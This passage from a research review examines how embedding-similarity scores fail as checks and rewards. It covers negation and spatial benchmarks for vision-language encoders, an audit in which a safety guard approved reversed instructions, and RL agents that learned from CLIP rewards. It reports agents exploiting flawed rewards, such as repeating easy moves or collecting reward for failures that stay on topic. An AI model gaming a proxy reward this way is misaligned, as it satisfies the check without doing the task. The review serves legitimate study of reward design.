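These figures look much better than the Winoground ones, but they are hard to interpret. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) describes SugarCrepe as "known to be hackable" and puts more trust in its successor, SugarCrepe++, which also tests whether an encoder accepts a correct caption in different words. CLoVe, which was trained on altered captions, had the highest SugarCrepe score of the 22 encoders, at 84.9%, but got 56.1% on SugarCrepe++, well below CLIP's 65.5%. It may have learned to recognise altered captions more than to check them against the photo. Neither test includes a photo that fits the false caption, so neither measures whether an encoder can rank two behaviours under one instruction.

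### Position and negation

What'sUp, a test of spatial relations from 2023, uses photos of two objects in different arrangements, such as a mug on a table and the same mug under it. Delisle and Perona broke CLIP's results down by preposition. Chance is 50% in both columns:

| Relation in the photo | Own caption scores higher than the opposite one | Own photo scores higher than the opposite one |
|---|---|---|
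| on | 92.2% | 74.8% |
| under | 22.3% | 36.9% |
| left of | 90.7% | 49.8% |
| right of | 11.2% | 51.7% |
| in front of | 80.4% | 38.2% |
| behind | 10.8% | 63.7% |

In the middle column, CLIP gives "left of" a higher score than "right of" for nearly every photo, so it is right about nine times in ten when the object is on the left and one time in ten when it is on the right. A researcher who tested only "on", "left of" and "in front of" would think CLIP understood space quite well. The last column shows the comparison a reward makes. CLIP's accuracy there is about chance for left and right, so a reward for placing a cup to the left of a plate would favour the wrong side about half the time.

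The 22 encoders' strict group scores ranged from 0.5% to 5.4%, below the chance level of 16.7%. The large SigLIP 2 got 4.2%.

For negation, Alhamoud and colleagues published NegBench in 2025. One part gives an encoder a photo and four captions, which describe objects as present or absent, and the right caption must get the highest score. Another part is a search task with negated queries. When Alshehri and colleagues ran both parts in 2026, the results pointed in opposite directions:

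| Encoder | Right caption of four (chance 25%) | Right photo in the top five, negated queries | Right photo in the top five, ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 39.3% | 48.0% | 55.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 27.2% | 64.1% | 73.5% |

SigLIP 2 is better at image search, even when the query contains a negation, but it chooses among the four captions hardly better than chance. Most photos in a large collection are off topic, so an encoder can rank the right one in the top five mainly by matching the objects. The topic is much less helpful for choosing among the four captions.

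Fine-tuning on negated captions raised the score on the four-caption test to as much as 56.2%. Alshehri and colleagues then fixed the text instead of the photo, and checked whether "no person" and similar prompts scored higher with photos that lacked the object. The model that had scored 56.2% got this right only 10.9% of the time, slightly less often than ordinary CLIP. The other four fine-tuned models scored below 20%, while guessing would give 50%. The photos aren't matched, since one with a person differs from one without in many other ways. But the result is a good reason not to assume that improvement at choosing captions will carry over to a reward, which has to rank behaviours.

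Other small words also had little effect. When the researchers changed "and" to "or" in prompts about two objects, CLIP ranked photos in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between the two rankings. The correlation was 0.95 when they made only trivial changes to the wording.

### Edited trajectories and instructions

Huang and colleagues ran a test much closer to the use of encoders as rewards. They took true pairs of an instruction and a trajectory, which is a recorded stretch of play, from three games: Crafter (a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft), the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and Minigrid, a set of simple rooms full of coloured shapes. They then edited one side of each pair. The examples below use instructions from their Montezuma data:

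| Edit | Example | Has the agent still done the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Play the trajectory backwards | "climb down the middle ladder", with the agent going up | usually not |
| Negate the instruction | "do not climb down the middle ladder", with the agent going down | no |
| Join two tasks and swap their order on one side | fetch the key and open the door, with the door first | not if the order matters |
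| Join two tasks and cut the trajectory | fetch the key and open the door, with only the key | no |
| Join two tasks and cut the instruction | fetch the key, with both the key and the door | yes |

The edited pairs received high similarity scores in all three games. Huang and colleagues plot the scores but give no exact figure for the gap between true and edited pairs. They treat every edited pair as a failure, which is wrong for the last row, where the agent followed the instruction and then did something more. A few reversed trajectories may also match their instructions, since an agent that jumps over a skull still does so when the recording runs backwards. The negated instructions and the half-finished tasks are clear on-topic failures.

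The researchers had fine-tuned these encoders after their initial training on internet photos, using about 80,000 pairs each for Crafter and Minigrid and about 300 for Montezuma. The pairs included similar edited ones as hard negatives. Even this fine-tuning wasn't enough, although Montezuma's 300 pairs are a very small training set.

In Crafter, 98% of the ordinary test pairs that one fine-tuned encoder accepted at Huang and colleagues' cutoff were true matches. But the test included few of the half-finished or reversed attempts that a learning agent might produce, so the result was weak evidence that the encoder would work well as a reward.

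### Negated sentences

The same weakness appears when both sides of the comparison are text. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) studied general-purpose encoders, whose uses range from search to checking a language model's answers. In one example, people rated the similarity between "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. One encoder scored the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation of the original sentence 0.94. Of the nine encoders in the example, eight scored the negation higher than the paraphrase and one scored them equally.

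With a cutoff of 0.8, the thresholded reward from the first section would give the paraphrase (0.82 − 0.8)/0.2 = 0.10 and the negation 0.70, so training would favor the negation.

Cao then used a large set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether an encoder placed that sentence closer to its negation or to its original partner. The averages across encoders were as follows:

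| Human similarity rating of the partner | Negation scores higher than the partner |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 99% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 23% |

An encoder for sorting documents by topic should place "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" close together, since they have more in common than two sentences on different subjects, so the first row isn't a mistake in itself. The last row is more worrying for anyone who wants to reward correct answers, because in nearly a quarter of these cases a sentence that denies the original scores higher than one that people consider nearly equivalent to it.

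Cao concludes that the encoders give topic and syntax priority over negation. But a negated sentence also keeps almost all the words of the original, while a paraphrase replaces many of them, so the encoders may be responding to shared wording. The audit in the next section varies wording and meaning separately.

### Whether better encoders close the gap

Larger or better-trained encoders might solve these problems, and some scores have already risen. To measure this with fewer unrelated differences between images, Delisle and Perona built a test from 80 realistic synthetic scenes. An image generator made one change to a scene, such as a tin's colour or a mug's position, and left the rest alone. One of the researchers checked every result by hand and discarded 22%, leaving 1,776 pairs. On average, 8% of the pixels differ within a pair, compared with about 97% in Winoground.

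CLIP's image embeddings change very little after most of these edits. The average cosine similarity between a scene and its edited version is 0.986, compared with 0.609 between two unrelated scenes. All 22 encoders had group scores below chance, from 4.4% for the oldest small CLIP to 13.9% for the large SigLIP 2.

Model size alone made little difference. Three CLIP models of increasing size, trained on the same two billion captioned pictures, scored 7.8%, 8.4% and 8.4%. Training mattered more, since among encoders with image networks of about the same size, the score rose from 4.8% for OpenAI's original CLIP to 11.3% for SigLIP 2 and 13.7% for DreamLIP, which was trained on detailed new captions written by a language model that takes images as input.

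The average hides large differences between kinds of edit. These are group scores, with chance again at 16.7%:

| Edit | Small CLIP | Large SigLIP 2 | DreamLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one object's colour | 20.4% | 36.2% | 52.4% |
| Exchange two objects' colours | 2.2% | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| Change what someone is doing | 7.9% | 48.8% | 17.5% |
| Change the number of objects | 1.7% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
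| Remove an object | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Move one object | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The objection is therefore partly right. Newer encoders are much better at noticing a different colour or action, and a reward that depends on such a detail has probably improved. But they still score close to zero when the change is an object's position, and many robot tasks consist of moving objects. One likely reason is that people often mention colours and actions in captions but seldom say which side of the table a mug is on. Longer text also makes the detail harder to detect. The large SigLIP 2 scored 14.6% with short captions and 12.4% with long ones that contained the same decisive phrase.

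Training on altered captions seems to help a little when the pictures change too. NegCLIP, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained this way, scored 7.0%, while the small CLIP model it started from scored 4.4%. Delisle and Perona argue that such training doesn't help, but they compare NegCLIP with a CLIP model that scored 7.8% and has a different network and different training data.

These results don't prove Kang and colleagues' claim that a cosine can't capture these details. DreamLIP's 18.6% on exchanged colours is only about chance, but every other encoder got less than 6%, and better captions could plausibly explain the difference. The test also uses only synthetic pictures and English captions, and it includes no video, so it can't measure how well an encoder would follow a movement.

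Generative models, which read the picture and the text together instead of comparing two finished embeddings, can do better. Delisle and Perona tested three of them on a sample of 200 pairs, asking them to choose between two captions or two pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached a group score of 42.5%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 13.0% and 12.0%. Stronger models have appeared since. The tested models' answers can also depend on irrelevant details, such as the order of the pictures. Gemini chose the right picture 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30.0% when it came second.

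## An audit of text-similarity checks in agent software

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audits checks in working software, where a program compares two texts by cosine similarity and acts on whether the score passes a fixed cutoff. Unlike Cao's negation test, the audit varies wording and meaning separately.

### The checks and their cutoffs

Frias tested one production system end to end. Its guard compares an instruction with a rewritten version and is meant to raise an alarm if the meaning has changed. It defines drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity and raises the alarm when drift exceeds 0.4, or when the similarity is below 0.60.

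The other checks come from widely available toolkits for language-model applications, and Frias ran them at their default settings. LlamaIndex's answer grader passes an answer that scores at least 0.8 against the reference. A LangChain filter drops a document as redundant if it scores 0.95 or more against another. LangChain's *Document Transformers* reference page lists this default. The last check is from GPTCache, which stores a language model's answers and reuses them when a similar question arrives. Its default cutoff is 0.8.

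A keyword search of published code found 36 possible instances of similar checks. Frias opened 11 of them and found nine real cosine cutoffs, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95. The pattern therefore exists outside the audited system, but this sample can't show how common it is.

### Why a reversal looks like agreement

Changing one word is usually enough to reverse an instruction, while restating it in new words changes most of them. Frias measures shared wording with the Jaccard index, the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. "Withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" share three words out of five, for a score of 0.60. "Stop giving patients the medicine" means much the same as the first instruction but shares only "the" with it, one word out of eight, for a score of 0.13. In Frias's test data, natural reversals scored about 0.72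 against the original, and full restatements scored about 0.06.

An encoder that responded mainly to wording would therefore score reversals above restatements. Such a result is hard to interpret if every reversal in the test set is close in wording and every restatement is distant. The encoder might not detect the reversal at all, or it might detect it but give wording more weight.

Frias simulated such a test with ten close-worded reversals and ten distant-worded agreements for each of two tasks, telling whether two hypotheses are distinct and telling whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Nine encoder set-ups produced 18 results. The AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of them, meaning that every reversal scored higher than every agreement, and at most 0.04 in the other five. Taken at face value, this would mean that encoders rate texts with opposite meanings as more similar than texts that agree.

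### Separating wording from decision

The remedy is a two-by-two design, which gives each original instruction four variants. These are invented examples for "withhold the study drug", with the word overlap in brackets:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | "Withhold the study medicine" (0.60) | "Stop giving patients the medicine" (0.13) |
| Opposite decision | "Administer the study drug" (0.60) | "Keep giving patients the medicine" (0.13) |

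Frias compares the two cells within a column, where only the decision changes. The more obvious test, comparing the bottom left cell with the top right one, changes both the wording and the decision. Comparing cells within a row measures the response to wording. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask for this kind of evidence in *The Proxy Presumption*. Their checklist for embedding-based measures gives full marks only if researchers test that a measure is distinct from nuisance factors such as document length.

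Keeping the overlap equal was difficult. Frias's first hand-written set failed the overlap check because two groups that should have matched had average overlaps of 0.72 and 0.52. A language model wrote the final set, under a procedure that matched the overlap for each original without using any encoder. The final set has ten originals per task and 80 pairs in total.

All nine set-ups distinguished close wording from distant wording, with AUROCs of 0.975 to 1. With wording held constant, their AUROCs for the decision ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, with a median of about 0.73 on each task. The production guard's encoder scored 0.535 and 0.440, about chance. The two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90 when distinguishing a reversal from a paraphrase with equal overlap (about 0.72), the comparison closest to the guard's job.

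The better encoders are therefore sensitive to reversals, and the natural test greatly exaggerates their failure. But the test still fairly represents the text a check will receive, because people don't hold wording constant when they write reversals and paraphrases.

The confound also misled Frias. An early version of the study claimed that reversing an instruction moves its embedding less than restating it does, which was true in all 180 comparisons. A later review found that the reversals in these comparisons were worded more like the original instructions than the restatements were. With overlap held constant, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons, and Frias withdrew the claim and a second one that depended on it.

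Larger encoders may do better than the local models in this audit. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested encoders with 8 and 12 billion parameters on triplets made of a sentence, a reworded paraphrase and a closely worded sentence with a different meaning. The encoders were nearly perfect when the change was to a person or place, but did poorly when it was to an attribute or relation, as when "open pizza boxes" became "closed pizza boxes". These triplets have the confound that Frias describes, so the poor results may overstate how badly the encoders detect differences in meaning. The results for people and places show that a strong encoder can detect some kinds of change even when most of the wording is shared.

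### What the shipped cutoffs let through

The production guard caught none of 56 changes that broke the meaning of an instruction. In one, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" became an instruction to administer it, and the pair scored 0.9608 for similarity. The lowest score among the 56 was 0.832, far above the alarm level of 0.60. The guard also raised no alarm on the 15 faithful rewrites. It therefore approved every pair in this test, which does not match Frias's description of it as a safety check that "fires backwards".

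A stricter cutoff wouldn't have helped much. Even with a cutoff tuned on the test data, the guard's balanced accuracy couldn't exceed 0.58. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good cases a check accepts and the share of bad cases it rejects, so accepting everything scores 0.5. The guard did worst at ranking changes from "must" to "should" and changes of quantity, with AUROCs between 0 and 0.16. It was closer to chance on negations, at about 0.44. These test sets didn't hold wording constant, so these differences may partly reflect how many words each kind of change replaces.

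Frias then applied five cutoffs found in shipped software to all nine encoder set-ups and both tasks in the balanced data. Balanced accuracy had a median of 0.525 over the 90 combinations and never exceeded 0.700. One reason is that the best cutoff differed by 0.11 to 0.56 between close-worded and distant-worded pairs, so a fixed cutoff can't suit both. Some of the shipped values, such as 0.30, are also so low that almost any two texts on the same subject would probably pass.

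The answer grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. It accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often. The "answers" were the short instructions in Frias's data, and 42.5% is 17 of the 40 opposite-decision pairs. For real answers, *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) reports cosines above 0.99 between four language models' answers and reference summaries, although a second program judged that only 3.4% to 9.0% of the answers entailed the reference. An answer can be right without entailing a longer summary, so the others weren't all wrong, but scores this close to the maximum leave little room to tell good answers from bad.

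When two documents disagreed, the redundancy filter discarded one of them between 20% and 90% of the time, so an application could lose the only text that contradicts a mistake. None of the four toolkit test suites that Frias read included a pair with similar wording and opposite decisions, which may be why developers hadn't noticed the problem.

For caches there is much larger independent evidence. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, replayed about 210,000 requests from two public collections. "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription" are typical of the questions that a cache can confuse. The results at two cutoffs were:

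| Collection and cutoff | Requests answered from the cache | Requests given a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations, 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% |
| Chatbot conversations, 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% |
| Web searches, 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% |
| Web searches, 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% |

At a similarity cutoff of 0.80, about one in nine reused answers was wrong for conversations and two in five for searches. A human check found labeling errors in the collections that inflate these rates. Still, the gap between the collections fits the earlier point that relevance is a better stand-in for correctness when few on-topic answers are wrong. Raising the cutoff removes most errors but also most of the cache's usefulness.

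Frias's own numbers should be read with more caution. Each cell of the two-by-two design has only ten pairs per task, so most of the separate results for close and distant wording could individually be due to chance. One language model wrote the pairs in a narrow style of short software and clinical instructions, a single annotator labelled them, and only one deployed system went through the full audit. The nine set-ups use only seven encoders. The production guard clearly failed on these texts, but the error rates may not carry over to other software.

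### Repairs that did not hold up

Frias tried three repairs on the guard's two test sets. The second set came from a separate session of a language model that had seen neither the first set nor the code. In every column, 0.5 is chance:

| Repair | First test set | Separately written test set |
|---|---|---|
| Use the encoder that did best in the audit | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Combine the cosine with word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
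| Use a network that judges whether one text follows from the other | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Frias had predicted that the second repair would pass. The repair relied on the relation between wording and meaning staying the same, but that relation changed with the author. In the first set, faithful rewrites had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50, below the average for harmful changes. In the second, they ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, so overlap no longer helped much to distinguish them from harmful changes. A team that tested the repair only on its own examples would have shipped it. These figures are coarse, because the first set has only five faithful rewrites and the second has ten. The third repair's 0.533 has a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.71.

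Another pipeline in the audit moved its embeddings into hyperbolic space after training and compared distances there. This gives the same ranking as cosine similarity. All the embeddings have length 1, so they land at the same distance from the centre, and the distance between any two rises exactly when their cosine similarity falls.

Similarity checks can be improved with enough labelled examples from the same source. Xin and Abouelseoud added a small network that reads the new question and the stored answer together before the cache reuses that answer. Without further training, the network helped slightly on conversations but did worse than a plain similarity cutoff on searches. After training on labelled examples from each of three collections, it beat the cutoff at all 18 settings. The best gains were 0.9 to 6.9 percentage points more requests answered from the cache at the same error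 rate. However, on customer-support messages spanning several years, such training became harmful as the traffic changed. A narrower fix is to require an exact match on words that matter. *SemanticALLI*, a caching system for business data described in a 2026 paper of the same name, does this for "Show DDA Revenue by channel" and "Show GA4 Revenue by channel", which have a similarity score of about 0.96 but refer to incompatible figures.

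### From a check to a reward

A check and a reward can use the same encoder, reference and cosine, so they can make the same mistakes. A developer can turn a check into a reward by scoring a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. But a check is applied to texts that somebody else produced, and a wrong pass does harm once, whereas training on a wrong pass as a reward makes the same kind of answer more common.

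Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculate the effect for a common method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The key quantity is

$$J=P(\text{pass}\mid\text{right})-P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})$$

After the method divides rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$, right answers score $J/\sigma$ higher than wrong ones on average. Suppose half the answers are right, and a grader passes 70% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Then $J$ is 0.10, $\sigma$ is 0.48 and the difference is 0.21, compared with 2 for a perfect grader. Learning starts about a tenth as fast as with a perfect grader, but still in the right direction. The answer grader in Frias's audit had a $J$ between 0.025 and 0.175, so by this theory it would be a slow but usable reward. The guard approved everything, so its $J$ is 0 and a model would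 learn nothing from it.

The theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, but a similarity check favours wrong answers that resemble the reference. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested a comparable error by training language models on arithmetic with a check that also accepted numbers near the right one. By about step 50, the check was passing nearly every wrong answer the models gave. Almost all answers then earned the same reward, and progress stalled below the level reached with an exact check. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right number gave a lower error rate at the start but a worse final result. Moderate random errors in the check mostly just delayed learning. Numerical closeness differs from embedding similarity, but the experiment shows that the initial $J$, whether small or large, can be a poor predictor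 of the final result.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly conclude from 58 studies that the kind of error matters more than its frequency, and that wrong passes a model can learn to trigger do the most harm. They warn that tests on fixed texts may understate this danger, although nobody has measured the effect directly during training. Frias's audit could also overstate the danger, because a policy may rarely write the neat reversals that the test contains.

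A graded reward has no cutoff but still depends on the similarity score. In Frias's data, the average scores of same-decision and opposite-decision pairs differed by only 0.0009 to 0.087. Under the exponential formula with $\beta=0.05$, reward gaps of that size would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring kind by between 1.02 and 5.7. The reference itself always scores 1, so the reward peaks at a correct answer. But a policy that doesn't produce that wording may receive a higher reward for reversing the decision in similar words than for giving a correct answer in its own words.

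## Agents trained on image-text similarity

Researchers have trained simulated robots, game characters and phone-operating agents on image-text similarity. Some of these agents learned their tasks almost perfectly, while others did worse than agents without the similarity reward. Most of the successes were on tasks that a single picture can show.

### Poses of a simulated humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to hold eight poses. Its only reward was the cosine similarity between the current frame and a one-sentence description of the pose, and they used the first description they tried for each pose. Training took 10 million steps, in attempts of 100 steps. They chose the version of the agent with the highest similarity reward across four training runs, and one author watched 100 of its attempts. An attempt succeeded if the robot held the pose for at least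 half of the steps.

Five poses reached a 100% success rate: kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, standing with raised arms, and the splits. Hands on hips reached 64%, while arms crossed and standing on one leg stayed at 0%. The five successes are more convincing because the agent was chosen for having the highest similarity reward, so an on-topic failure with a higher reward would have been chosen instead.

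The researchers suspect that standing on one leg may be impossible in this simulator because the robot's feet are round. They think the other two poses, arms crossed and hands on hips, failed because they look much like ordinary standing and CLIP can't tell them apart. They didn't test either explanation, but the second fits the pattern of results. A robot standing with its arms by its sides already matches half of the prompt "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed", whereas no similarly easy pose comes that close to kneeling or the splits.

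Accumulating rewards also cause no problem when the task is to hold a pose. Every attempt lasts 100 steps whatever the robot does, so a robot that kneels early and stays down collects the most reward. In CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, an attempt usually ends when the pole falls, so any positive reward, even a constant one, would teach the agent to keep the pole up. Rocamonde and colleagues removed that rule, and agents trained on similarity still succeeded every time.

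In MountainCar, where a car has to get to the top of a hill, the similarity reward worked only once the plain line drawing had realistic textures. Realism also helped the kneeling humanoid, which succeeded in 36% of attempts with the simulator's original colours, 91% with more realistic colours, and 100% when the camera angle was also improved.

The size of the encoder mattered even more. They tried four CLIP models on kneeling, with two training runs each. The three smaller ones gave 0% and the largest gave 100%. This jump would have been hard to predict from the scores alone. The researchers labelled frames as kneeling or not kneeling and measured how well each encoder's scores $s$ matched the labels, using a distance $D$ based on the correlation $\rho$:

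$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma_{\text{label}}}{\sigma_{\text{score}}}\big(\bar s_{\text{kneeling}}-\bar s_{\text{other}}\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a standard deviation and $\bar s$ is an average score. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 0.71 for no correlation. It shrank steadily as encoders got larger, with no sign of a threshold.

One possible reason is that $D$ depends on averages, while strong optimisation pushes a policy towards the highest scores. Suppose 500 kneeling frames score 0.30 and 500 other frames score 0.20, which gives a correlation of 1. If ten of the other frames score 0.35 instead, the correlation is still 0.96, but the highest-scoring frames no longer show a kneeling robot.

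### Household objects and phone apps

Baumli and colleagues trained agents to pursue many goals, including some they hadn't practised. In Playhouse, a simulated home seen from a first-person view, the agents had to find an object, lift it, or put it next to another one. In AndroidEnv, an emulated Android phone, they had to open one of ten common apps, or one from a larger set that added fifty more. The agents never received the true reward, but the researchers recorded it during training, and it rose with the similarity reward in both environments.

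A systematic gap remained between the two rewards because the encoder made mistakes. Baumli and colleagues report seeing no reward hacking within their training budget, meaning that the true reward never fell while the similarity reward kept rising. On-topic failures could still have increased, because in the first of the two regimes that Luo and colleagues describe, the true reward rises as both successes and on-topic failures become more common. Longer training might also have reached the second regime.

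The softmax reward probably suited these tasks well. When the agent opens the wrong app, the description of that app may well be among the alternatives and receive most of the probability.

Here too, larger encoders did better. As they grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they became more accurate on recorded Playhouse attempts, and agents trained on them earned more true reward. The wording of the goal also mattered. On the phone, "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]". The researchers suggest this is because web captions describe what a picture shows and seldom use action verbs. This result is expected if the score measures association between pictures and captions, and it means the best wording for a reward may not be an instruction.

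### Robot arms and Minecraft

Sontakke and colleagues had some success with movements, which a single picture can't fully show. Their encoder was trained on short clips of people doing everyday tasks, and it scored a video of the whole attempt. In Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, agents given only a text description learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button. These agents earned more than twice as much true reward as two imitation methods that learned from a single demonstration.

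A video can replace the text. In a simulated kitchen, one recording per task was enough to teach an agent to move a kettle and open two kinds of cabinet. The agent also copied the style of the recording. In one case it imitated a twirl of the wrist, missed the handle, and still opened the door by pushing near the hinge. The similarity reward led to success here, but it clearly depended on more than the outcome.

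On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup or opening a tap, the robot sometimes approached the right object but failed to finish. Its behaviour was relevant to the task but incorrect, and training on one full demonstration turned these failures into successes. When Sontakke and colleagues replaced the video encoder with ordinary CLIP and scored only the last frame, the reward gave no useful signal. They suggest that CLIP recognises the objects but has no information about movement.

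Sontakke and colleagues chose the best version of each agent by its true reward, which Rocamonde and colleagues didn't do. This choice requires a coded test of success, and Sontakke and colleagues acknowledge that without one, a person would have to monitor the agent. Their results therefore show that training on similarity can produce a successful policy at some point, but not that the similarity score could be used to identify it.

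MineCLIP, the encoder from *MineDojo*, had the advantage of learning from YouTube videos of Minecraft. Fan and colleagues report strong results with it, and good agreement with human judges on creative tasks. However, Baumli and colleagues point out that it only supplemented a true success reward wherever the game could supply one. In those tasks, an agent that was active near a cow but didn't hunt it would still miss the main reward.

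### Similarity against novelty in three games

Huang and colleagues report the most thorough negative result, from agents that follow a walkthrough in Crafter, Montezuma's Revenge and Minigrid. All the agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and received the game's own rare rewards. Some also received a similarity reward, based on either the latest frame or the change over recent frames. Others received a novelty reward, which uses no instructions and rewards the agent for observations it hasn't seen before.

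| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter | Average difference from novelty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | – |
| Similarity, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |
| Similarity, recent change | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |
| Latest frame plus novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 | −38% |
| Recent change plus novelty | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 | −27% |

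On average, the agents did worse with a similarity reward than with no added reward. Adding similarity to a novelty reward also lowered the score by more than a quarter.

These scores aren't success rates. If $s_k$ is how often the agent completes subtask $k$ of $N$, in percent, then

$$\text{Score}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ln(1+s_k)\Big)-1$$

An agent that completes each of two subtasks half the time scores 50, while one that always completes the first and never the second scores 9. An agent that repeats an easy subtask and neglects the rest therefore gets a much lower score, which is reasonable if it is meant to follow a whole walkthrough.

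The averages combine very different results from the individual games. In Montezuma's Revenge, rewarding similarity made almost no difference compared with plain training. In Crafter it lowered the score by more than a third, but the walkthrough was partly responsible. Crafter requires the agent to find food and fight off zombies, and a fixed list of instructions for mining a diamond doesn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks. Huang and colleagues found that no agent given instructions beat plain training in Crafter, whichever reward it used. The clearest evidence of harm comes from Minigrid, where rewarding similarity to the latest frame halved the score compared with plain training. Rewarding similarity to recent change lowered the score less, and the result varied so much between runs that the drop could be due to chance.

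In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to fetch a key and escape from a room, but a map of its similarity rewards showed that it received them across large parts of the room, including for falling off cliffs. It tended to repeat easy movements, such as walking in the right direction, instead of making the well-timed jumps the task needs. In Minigrid, the encoder also made the opposite error, often failing to reward an agent that had reached its goal.

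The program probably made false positives worse by adding up the similarity rewards for the current instruction and moving on to the next one when the total reached 2. If each step gave a reward of 0.25, an agent could get past "jump to grab the key" by spending eight steps near the key without grabbing it. It would then receive rewards for approaching a door it couldn't open.

Du and colleagues reported good results from caption similarity in Crafter, but they had simplified the controls and used information from inside the game. Huang and colleagues found that in the original game, the Du agent did no better than agents trained on novelty alone.

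### Artificial errors

It's hard to tell from these results how much of the damage came from false positives, since the encoders also missed successes and performed poorly on unfamiliar pictures. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced the encoder with a program that read the agent's position directly from Montezuma's Revenge and then added errors on purpose.

One test compared removing a percentage of the correct rewards with adding a small one-time reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of locations on the map. The added rewards did more harm, but the comparison is uneven because the map has many more locations than there are subgoals, so the same percentage adds many more rewards than it removes.

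A second test used three rooms and gave exact figures. The speed column is the area under the curve of reward over training, so a higher number means that the agent learned faster:

| Added reward | Speed | Runs that reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | no run succeeded | 0% |
| Novelty | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct walkthrough rewards | 0.287 | 100% |
| Novelty plus correct walkthrough rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
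| Novelty plus rewards for near misses | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Novelty plus rewards in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The near-miss version gave a small reward whenever the agent came within a set distance of the right place, so an agent falling off a cliff could earn it by passing close enough. The last version rewarded agents for following later instructions even if they had skipped earlier ones. Those agents kept trying to "walk left to the door" without the key that opens it, despite the novelty reward. An agent that followed every instruction would still have earned the most in total, but few got that far.

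No encoder was involved, so unrealistic graphics or poor captions can't explain these failures. They show that rewarding the right steps in the wrong order is enough to ruin training. The test doesn't measure how often a real encoder makes such errors, though the same researchers had found high similarity scores for recordings with the steps swapped.

Huang and colleagues take these results as support for their view that false positives are worse than false negatives. They treat novelty alone as a walkthrough reward that misses every success, and it did much better than either version with false positives. But novelty alone was enough to solve this task, partly because the agent found a shortcut by jumping straight to a rope, so correct walkthrough rewards had little to add. Without novelty, removing all the correct rewards reduced success from 100% to 0%. The harm from false negatives therefore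 depends on whether the agent has another way to find the goal.

### Later runs on raw similarity

More recently, *ARM-FM* (2025) tested Rocamonde and colleagues' reward, including the optional baseline prompt, on Minigrid tasks that required agents to fetch keys, open doors and reach a particular room. The agents made no progress on any of the tasks.

*MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause of such failures in Meta-World. It compared CLIP embeddings of pictures of five tasks taken from three camera positions, and found that they grouped by camera position rather than by task. The similarity reward also fluctuated during a perfect run in which the arm presses a button from above, and sometimes fell as the arm approached the button. An agent trained on this signal would lose reward for some correct movements. The paper adds that irrelevant actions often earn small positive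 scores, which an agent can collect instead of making progress.

Their findings seem to conflict with those of Sontakke and colleagues, whose scores in Meta-World generally tracked true reward best when the text described the right task. But the two groups used different encoders, and Sontakke and colleagues themselves found ordinary CLIP useless in Meta-World. Sontakke and colleagues also compared whole videos, so their check didn't require the score to rise from one frame to the next.

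The most positive recent result is from Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*. Their score combines similarity to the goal text with a penalty for similarity to the first frame:

$$\Phi(o_t)=0.7\cos\big(f(o_t),g(l)\big)-0.3\cos\big(f(o_t),f(o_0)\big)$$

They first checked the score on six successful recordings from five robot tasks, using four frames from each recording. It rose in 13 of the 18 steps between frames, and coin flips would do at least that well about one time in twenty. It rose steadily throughout only two of the six recordings. Small objects gave the weakest signal. In a task where the robot has to push a peg into a hole, the peg is about 7 pixels long in the encoder's input.

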